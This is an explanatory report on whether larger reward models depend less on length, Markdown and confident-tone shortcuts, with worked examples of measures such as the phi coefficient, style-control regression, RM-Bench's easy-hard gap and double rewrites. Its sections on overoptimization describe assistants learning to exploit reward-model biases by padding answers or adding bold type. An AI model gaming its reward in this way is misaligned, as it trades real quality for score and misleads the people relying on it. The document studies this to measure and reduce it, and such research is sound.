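# Whether larger reward models rely less on length and stylistic shortcuts

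## Reward models and the surface features they can learn

A reward model, which some authors call a preference model, is a language model that scores answers in place of a human judge. It takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because training an assistant takes a great many judgements, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

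Much later work follows the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT project set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained language model, on answers that people had written. They then removed its last layer, which turns internal activations into words, and trained the model to output one number instead. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, each ranking four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

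The reward model learns only from these labels, which don't record why a contractor preferred the chosen answer. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on one group of contractors predicted the choices of people outside the group with 69.6% accuracy.

### From pairs to scores

To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model sets the probability that a judge prefers A at

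P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives both this form and an equivalent one, exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)). In either form, the difference between the scores is the log odds that the judge picks A. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

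Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The loss is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, if the annotator chose A, and −ln(0.18), about 1.70, if the annotator chose B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.18 if the annotator chose A and 0.82 if the annotator chose B. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong, and any feature that helps predict the annotator's choice on those pairs will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

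Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result of this calculation, so a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. Scores from different reward models, such as a small one and a large one, are also not directly comparable.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N is simpler and involves no further training. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

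Both methods optimize answers for the reward model's score, and both can do so to the point where the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a synthetic setup where a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and then optimized answers against the proxies. As optimization raised the proxy score, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

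A small stylistic bias in a reward model can have large effects on the assistant trained with it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that an assistant can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content. If the reward model favors bold type, the assistant will quickly learn to use more of it.

### Length, formatting and tone

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the training labels but does not itself make an answer better. Researchers have studied length the most. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder. Annotators may favour longer answers, or the longer answers in the data may happen to be better, and the labels alone are not enough to separate these two explanations.

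Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured length bias in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an overall accuracy of 70.1%. It preferred the chosen answer 80.7% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 56.9% of the time when it was shorter.

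A model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would do better than chance on pairs with the same 58% preference for the longer answer. It would minimize its loss by always scoring the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points, higher. A real reward model detects many other features, but it can still lower its loss by favoring length from the start of training.

Reward models can also learn to favour formatting. Chat assistants write in Markdown, which uses plain-text marks that display as headers, bold type and lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that structured answers may be overrepresented among those annotators preferred, so a reward model learns to favour lists even where prose would suit the question better. To isolate such effects, Zhang and colleagues removed a given formatting pattern from answers that contained it and had several models compare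 the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. A model with no formatting bias should favour the version with the pattern about half the time.

| Model | Bold type | Lists | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% | 21% |

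These win rates from Zhang and colleagues show strong but uneven biases. Bold type helps in three of the four models and hurts in Zephyr, and an affirmative tone usually lowers the score. Every model here has 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their differences must come from something other than size, and the training data is an obvious candidate. In a separate experiment, the same researchers removed every answer containing a list from a reward model's training data, and the model favoured lists 51% of the time. When they added biased pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data, that rose to 77.5%.

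Headers are harder to assess on their own because studies often treat Markdown as a single feature, and researchers who count marks separately tend to leave headers out. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type.

Confident tone is a less visible cue than a bulleted list. Its opposite is hedging, which expresses uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced part of chat assistants' overconfidence to the human feedback stage and found that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty. This bias differs slightly from a preference for emphatic certainty, since a plain statement ("It's Nouakchott") is neither hedged nor emphatic. *Taming Overconfidence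 in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models more directly by appending different numerical confidence scores to the same answer. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with high confidence, for both chosen and rejected answers.

Researchers keep identifying more surface features that reward models can learn. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark for superficial quality with separate subsets for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. But most of the evidence on the effect of model size concerns length and Markdown.

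### Schrödinger's cat

An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that varies the correctness and style of answers separately, shows how content and length can push a reward model's score in opposite directions. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer explains in one sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, gives it a score of 4.48.

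Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, because entanglement is a relation between linked particles and has no part in the story. The false sentence scores 4.47, almost the same as the correct one. Adding the closing clause "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false sentence raises its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

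The factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores, the model gives the long wrong answer about a 54.5% chance of beating the short correct one. That lead is narrow, but best-of-N selects the highest score whatever the margin, so it would keep the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues picked the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. It also doesn't show whether the model responded to length itself or to the kind of remark in the clause, which sounds like added insight.

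### When length is not a shortcut

A good reward model can give some weight to length, because longer answers often contain more. An explanation with supporting evidence usually beats a brief, vague reply, and some users ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues, whose method aims to remove the effect of length from the score, acknowledge that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

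Heavy-handed corrections run into this difficulty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results from Bu and colleagues on two ways of weakening the link between score and length: balancing the training data, and splitting the reward model's output into separate parts for length and quality. Both methods weakened the link, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

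Measuring length bias requires some way to hold quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions because a correct solution stays correct whether it states only the result or runs hundreds of words longer. Its standard is that length should not change the reward when correctness stays the same, and that wordiness alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This standard is harder to apply to open-ended questions, where adding words usually adds some content too. For these questions, length bias means a tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants, so any estimate of it depends on how well the researcher has measured quality.

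### Two meanings of "larger"

A reward model can be larger because it has more parameters or because it was trained on more preference pairs. Extra parameters may let the model learn more from the same labels. Extra pairs from the same annotators provide more information about quality, but also more examples of any preference those annotators have for longer responses.

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each. In a separate set of runs, they kept the model at 12 million parameters and varied the amount of data. Larger models and more data both led to higher gold scores after optimization, though the trend was cleaner for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

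Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the effect of data more closely, using proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that when data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 300 comparisons to 90,000 would therefore raise the gain by only about 40%.

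Neither study shows whether larger reward models rely less on style, because each measures accuracy against another reward model. If that gold model favours long answers, a proxy that also favours them counts as accurate. Comparisons of released reward models often can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in training data and underlying language model as well as parameter count.

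A test of whether larger reward models rely less on shortcuts could increase the number of parameters while keeping the preference pairs fixed, or increase the number of pairs while keeping the model fixed. In either case, the test should control for answer quality and measure how much of the remaining variation in score is associated with length, formatting and tone. If reliance on these features declines with scale, that share should fall as the model or dataset grows. Higher accuracy alone would not show such a decline, because on data where the longer answer usually wins, a reward model can become more accurate by relying more on length.

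## Ways to measure how far a score depends on style

Researchers have five main ways to measure how much a reward model relies on style, and these can give different results for the same model. Reward-length correlation, the phi coefficient and style-control regression use unaltered answers. The easy-hard gap and the style rewrite use deliberately restyled answers. These two take more resources to run but come closer to showing cause and effect.

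### Reward-length correlation

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation between an answer's length and its score, which runs from −1 to 1. A researcher can pool the answers to all prompts and compute one correlation, or compute it separately for each prompt and average the results. The two methods can give opposite signs.

| Prompt | Lengths of three answers (words) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
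| Name the capital of Mauritania | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 110, 120, 130 | 6, 5, 4 |

Within each prompt, longer answers score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. The correlation across all six answers is 0.79, because the prompt with the long answers also has the higher scores. The within-prompt correlation is usually more useful, because reward-model training and best-of-N only compare answers to the same prompt.

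In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the within-prompt correlation between length and reward for reward models built on LLaMA-7B, drawing eight answers per prompt. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). They then repeated the measurement after balancing the training data by discarding pairs until, for any given length difference, the longer answer was as likely to be rejected as chosen.

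| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length, so a slight bias in the labels can evidently become a strong one in the scores. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it lowered accuracy by about eight or nine points and left the WebGPT model close to chance. On RLCD it barely changed the correlation, so an uneven count of long and short winners can't be the only source of length bias. Adding pairs in which an on-topic answer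 beats an answer to a different prompt worked better, lowering the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

The same study estimated how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from length. Singhal and colleagues trained assistants with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On RLCD, 27% of the gain did not come from length, and on Stack, 53% did not.

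They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length and gave the highest reward to answers near a target length somewhat above the starting model's average. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the resulting assistants with the starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only assistant won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for an assistant trained with the ordinary reward model. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. A length-only reward therefore reproduced most or all of the measured improvement.

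The simulated annotators' possible bias towards long answers doesn't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only assistants. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding during training and encouraged more descriptive text.

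The correlation between score and length can't by itself separate a shortcut from a justified preference for longer answers. It also depends on what the annotators were judging. A reward model that the team trained on harmlessness labels had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because short refusals are often harmless. The team also trained reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and found slightly higher accuracy, but did not check their length correlation.

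### The phi coefficient

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tracks style dependence in reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation for two variables that each take only two values. One variable records which of two answers is longer, and the other records which answer the model scores higher.

| | Model prefers A | Model prefers B |
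|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 70 | 30 |
| B is longer | 30 | 70 |

To get phi, multiply the two cells where the model prefers the longer answer, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (70 × 70 − 30 × 30) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.40

When the totals are even, as here, phi is twice the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer, minus one. A model that picks the longer answer 70% of the time has a phi of 0.40.

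The same calculation with human labels instead of the model's choices gives the label-style correlation. If annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of these pairs, that correlation is 0.20. Subtracting it from the model's 0.40 leaves an excess reliance of 0.20, the part of the model's dependence on length that the labels don't account for.

The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a rough calculation of excess reliance for a real reward model. Their annotators preferred the longer answer 58% of the time, which gives a phi of about 0.16. The reward model's accuracies on the two kinds of pair imply that it preferred the longer answer about 65% of the time, which gives a phi of about 0.30. Its excess reliance was therefore about 0.14.

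Comparing a model's phi with that of the labels is better than comparing it with zero, because a model that agreed with every label would have the same phi as the labels. For the same reason, excess reliance tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever caused the improvement. A useless model can also have a low phi. A coin flip has a phi of zero, which is 0.20 below the human figure in the example. Excess reliance is therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy is reported with it.

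Phi also doesn't account for the size of a difference. An answer that is one word longer counts the same as one that is 500 words longer, and a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

### Style-control regression

Style control started as a way to rank chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to estimate each chatbot's strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to this model: the counts of tokens, Markdown lists, headers and bold elements. Each feature enters as a proportional difference, (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the counts for the two answers, and is then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

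In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the rankings and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone by adding the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

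In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar regression to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's. The regression has terms for the chatbot, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting it, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the chatbot would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

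"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for response length by telling chatbots to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that difference was modest (p = 0.07).

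Wang and colleagues adapted style control to reward models. For each preference pair they compute

R = α × (score difference) + β × (style difference)

and treat R as the log odds that the annotator prefers A. The style difference covers the same four features as on Chatbot Arena, each with its own β. The regression chooses α and β to fit the human labels as closely as possible. The style-control gap is the model's accuracy when R makes the choice, minus its accuracy when β is zero and only the scores count.

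Suppose response A has 300 tokens, response B has 100, and neither uses Markdown. The length difference is 200/400, or 0.5, leaving out the final normalisation. The reward model scores A 0.3 points below B, but the annotator chose A, so the model is wrong on the scores alone. If α is 1 and the β for length is 0.8, then R = −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, which favours A. The pair now counts as correct because the regression added the annotators' preference for length, which the reward model lacked.

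The gap can also be positive for the opposite reason, that the regression corrects a reward model that overweights length. Suppose the model scores the long answer 0.3 points higher, the annotator chose the short one, and β is −0.8. R is then −0.1, and the pair again counts as correct. A gap that widens with model size is therefore consistent with falling reliance on length only if β is positive, meaning that the labels favour long answers more than the scores do.

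Style control can raise the accuracy of a reward model that ignores length. Wang and colleagues found a risk of this in MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems that pairs correct and incorrect answers from the same chatbot. The phi coefficient between correctness and length was between −0.13 and 0.05 for three of the four chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku it was −0.62, which implies that the shorter answer was correct in roughly 81% of pairs.

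Suppose a reward model with no length bias is right on 70% of the Haiku pairs. A regression with a large negative β could raise that to about 81% by picking the shorter answer nearly every time. The 11-point gain would come entirely from the test set, since the model had no bias to remove. Wang and colleagues excluded Haiku's answers from the test.

Regression doesn't remove the confounding between length and quality that Shen and colleagues described. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Arena raises a similar concern about tone, because positive sentiment may go with better answers. A developer could also exploit this weakness deliberately by cutting short the answers on which a chatbot does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

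Methods that correct the scores themselves have to make an assumption about how quality relates to length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average score of answers of similar length. If answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 1.8, the method lowers the score of a 300-word answer by 0.8 points relative to a 100-word answer. This is correct only if true quality does not vary with length on average, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. If 0.5 of those points reflect better quality in the longer answers, the correction removes them too.

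### The easy-hard gap

RM-Bench avoids this problem by giving right and wrong answers the same set of styles. Liu and colleagues start with a right and a wrong answer in detailed Markdown, ask GPT-4o to strip out the formatting, and then ask it to summarise the plain text. Each answer then has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. Here are invented figures for one reward model.

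| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer in Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | 70% | 45% | 35% |
| Right answer detailed | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| Right answer in Markdown | 92% | 80% | 74% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more attractive style. Here it is 85.7%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Here it is 46.7%. The difference between the two, the easy-hard gap, is 39 points. Normal accuracy, as Liu and colleagues call it, is the average of the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style. Here it is 72%.

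Because every right and wrong answer appears in all three styles, the gap can't arise from long answers being right more often. It can still reflect content as well as style, because the concise version leaves things out and a reward model may prefer the detailed version for its extra information. The benchmark also has no concise Markdown version, so it measures the effect of formatting only on long answers.

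The difference in length between styles varies greatly by subject. Correct answers to chat prompts average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in Markdown, while for code the averages are 503 and 664. A smaller gap in scores between styles on code might therefore only reflect the smaller difference in length.

Style can affect a reward model's scores even when the accuracy gap is zero. Suppose a model always scores the right content five points above the wrong content and adds two points for Markdown. It gets every comparison right, so the gap is zero, but an assistant trained on its scores still gets two extra points for using Markdown.

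### The score change under a style rewrite

The most direct test is to change one style feature of an answer and record how much the score changes. The average change over many answers estimates the causal effect of that feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect as the expected difference in reward between two versions of an answer that differ in only one attribute.

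Comparing the average scores of answers with and without an attribute can give a misleading estimate of how that attribute affects the score. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative sentiment, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

Rewriting has a similar weakness, because the language model that does the rewriting changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is asked to change. They therefore rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 2.0. GPT-4o lengthens it and fixes the typos, and the new version scores 3.0. GPT-4o then shortens that version, producing a short answer without typos that scores 2.6. Comparing the long version with the original gives an effect of 1.0, but 0.6 of that came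 from fixing typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the effect of length alone, 0.4.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption is plausible for typos but harder to defend for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove some. Lengthening short answers and shortening long ones can also have effects of different sizes, and Reber and colleagues advise choosing whichever effect suits the question.

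### When correlation falls and the effect does not

The correlation between a reward model's score and answer length can drop while the causal effect of length on the score stays the same. Suppose a small model's score is quality + length, with both measured in standard deviations and uncorrelated in the test answers. The correlation between score and length is then 1/√2, or 0.71. If a larger model detects quality better and its score is 3 × quality + length, the correlation is 1/√10, or 0.32. In both models, making an answer one standard deviation longer at the same quality adds one point to the score.

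Whether the larger reward model relies less on length depends on how people use it. In best-of-N, it will choose long answers for their length less often, because differences in quality outweigh differences in length in more cases. In reinforcement learning, the assistant can make its answers longer whenever that raises its score, and the larger model rewards added length as much as the smaller one did.

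Correlation can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a score equals quality plus half of length, again in standard deviations, and longer answers in the test set tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between quality and length. The two influences cancel, so the correlation between score and length is zero, even though lengthening an answer without changing its quality would still raise its score.

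Comparing rewrite results across model sizes requires a common scale. The longer version scores one point higher in both models, but one point is 0.71 standard deviations of the small model's scores and only 0.32 of the larger model's. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the effect look smaller in the larger model, though it is the same in raw points. Counting how often the longer version wins would also show no change, since it wins every time in both models.

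## Why a larger model might depend less on length, and why the dependence need not vanish

If longer answers tend to be better, a reward model that only partly captures what makes an answer good can improve its predictions by giving some credit for length. A model that detects quality reliably gains less from doing so. A simple calculation based on this reasoning gives a prediction about model size and shows which part of the dependence on length would remain in a model that detected quality perfectly.

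### An illustration with a noisy view of quality

Let q be an answer's quality and l its length, both with an average of zero and a variance of one, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The annotators' preference is

m = q + γ × l

where γ is their own taste for length, meaning how much more they value a longer answer of the same quality. The reward model reads length exactly, but its signal of quality is q plus random error with variance τ². A larger reward model, by assumption, has a smaller τ². The setup and its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate from data.

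From length alone, the best linear guess at quality is ρl. The quality signal then moves the guess part of the way towards itself, by the fraction

k = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

The numerator is the variance in quality that length can't explain, and the denominator adds the noise. A perfect signal has a k of 1, and a very noisy one has a k near 0. The estimate of quality is therefore ρl + k × (signal − ρl). Adding the annotators' taste, γl, and collecting terms gives

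score = k × signal + (γ + ρ(1 − k)) × l

The weight on length has two parts. The term ρ(1 − k) arises because length stands in for quality that the model can't detect, and it shrinks to zero as k approaches 1. The taste γ does not depend on k. With ρ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance τ² | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Weight on length | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
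| Correlation between score and length | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Excess reliance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |

Each correlation is the covariance between score and length, ρ + γ = 0.5, divided by the standard deviation of the score, √((ρ + γ)² + k(1 − ρ²)). For k = 0.5 that is 0.5/√0.67, or 0.61. The annotators' preference m has a variance of 1 + γ² + 2ργ = 1.09, so its correlation with length, the label-style correlation, is 0.5/√1.09, or 0.48. The model with perfect perception matches this exactly. Better perception of quality therefore removes the excess reliance on length but not the reliance inherited from the annotators.

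The measured effect of model size depends on the measure. Between the weakest and the strongest model, the weight on length falls by two thirds, but the correlation falls by only about a fifth. A style rewrite should therefore show a much larger effect of size than a correlation would. Regressing the raw scores on length alone would show no effect, because the slope is 0.5 in all three models. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines a model's "linear reliance" on a set of features by the coefficients of such a regression, so its measure would miss the entire change if length were the only feature.

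The prediction also depends on the sign of ρ. If longer answers were worse on average, with ρ = −0.4, the weight on length would be −0.10 at k = 0.5 and +0.10 at k = 1. The larger model would then reward length while the smaller one penalized it, because the larger model would no longer use length as a sign of a worse answer.

### Inherited and excess reliance in practice

The exact match at k = 1 requires annotators to report their preferences without error. Suppose random error increases the variance of each judgement by 50%. Two such annotators would agree on about 73% of pairs, close to the rate that Ouyang and colleagues measured. The correlation between length and a single annotator's judgement would drop from 0.48 to 0.39, but the correlation for a model with perfect perception would still be 0.48. The model would appear to rely on length too much, by 0.09, only because it had averaged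 out the annotators' errors. A small positive excess in a large reward model is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

The labels alone can't separate the inherited part into a justified preference for better answers and a preference for length itself, because of the confounding that Shen and colleagues described. In the illustration, the first contributes 0.4 and the second 0.1 to the covariance of 0.5. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that collecting more of the same preference data doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

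Comparing reward models with people on rewritten answers gives some idea of how far people share the models' style preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* exaggerated one style feature at a time and compared the choices of four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with majority votes by human judges. For lists, the models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, so most of their preference for structure matches a human one. They disagreed in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features tested, the features' average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

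The training labels don't fully account for this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Jargon had only a weak advantage in the labels but produced one of the largest disagreements. The illustration offers a possible reason. Technical terms may correlate with expertise in ordinary answers, which makes ρ positive, even though people dislike them when a rewrite adds them needlessly.

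### Easy features first, exceptions later

The calculation assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Research on shortcut learning studies how training proceeds, and finds that it favours simple features. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that neural networks learn simple functions before complex ones. In an extreme case from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), where every feature predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest feature, although they could have learned the others.

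Length doesn't predict preferences perfectly, so a reward model that used only length would keep misjudging the pairs where the shorter answer won. Researchers call such exceptions minority examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) found that minority examples overlap with the examples a model forgets during training or never learns.

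According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear model will fail on minority examples when the strength of the shortcut feature times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the true feature, where α is the share of the data in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the test pairs of Zhao and colleagues, the longer answer won 58% of the time, so length would have to be more than six times as strong a feature as quality to meet this condition. For structured answers, which won 65.5% of the time, the figure is about three times. Nobody has measured these strengths in a reward model, but length is much easier to detect than quality.

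Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models resist shortcuts because they generalize from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Length may therefore be easier to resist than a rarer cue, since 42% of Zhao and colleagues' pairs are counterexamples to it and a rarer cue may have few.

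The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the number needed to record each label given the rule's prediction. Simple rules take fewer bits to state, while complex, accurate rules take fewer bits per label, so the best choice shifts toward complex, accurate ones as the dataset grows.

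A rule that picks the longer answer and is right 58% of the time needs about 0.98 bits per pair to encode the preference labels. A quality rule that is right 70% of the time needs about 0.88. If the quality rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 100,000 pairs. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex rules. If it cut the difference to 1,000 bits, the quality rule would become the better choice after about 10,000 pairs. This is one way extra parameters could help without more preference data, provided that larger pretrained models already represent quality in a more usable form.

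Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, where a network had to judge whether the digit was above or below five. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Across many variants of their tasks, the dataset sizes at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, whereas a reward model can combine length and quality from the start.

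Other work suggests that shortcuts learned early can have lasting effects on a network's representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that simple features can remain more strongly represented than complex ones even after the network has learned to compute both equally well.

Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can also preserve a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied a case where the model detects the true feature exactly and the labels depend on nothing else. With no penalty and enough data, linear regression on average learns no dependence on the shortcut. A penalty favors spreading the prediction over two correlated features, because this reduces the large weight on the true feature. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.4 and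 the penalty strength is 0.1, the best weights are about 0.90 on quality and 0.04 on length, even though length has no effect on the labels. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that minimizes test error leaves some dependence on the shortcut.

They also found that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer doesn't set one. The penalty weakens as training examples are added, but adding parameters doesn't bring it to zero. Reward models are far more complicated than these networks, so the result shows only that size alone doesn't guarantee that a shortcut will disappear.

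### How size could increase the dependence

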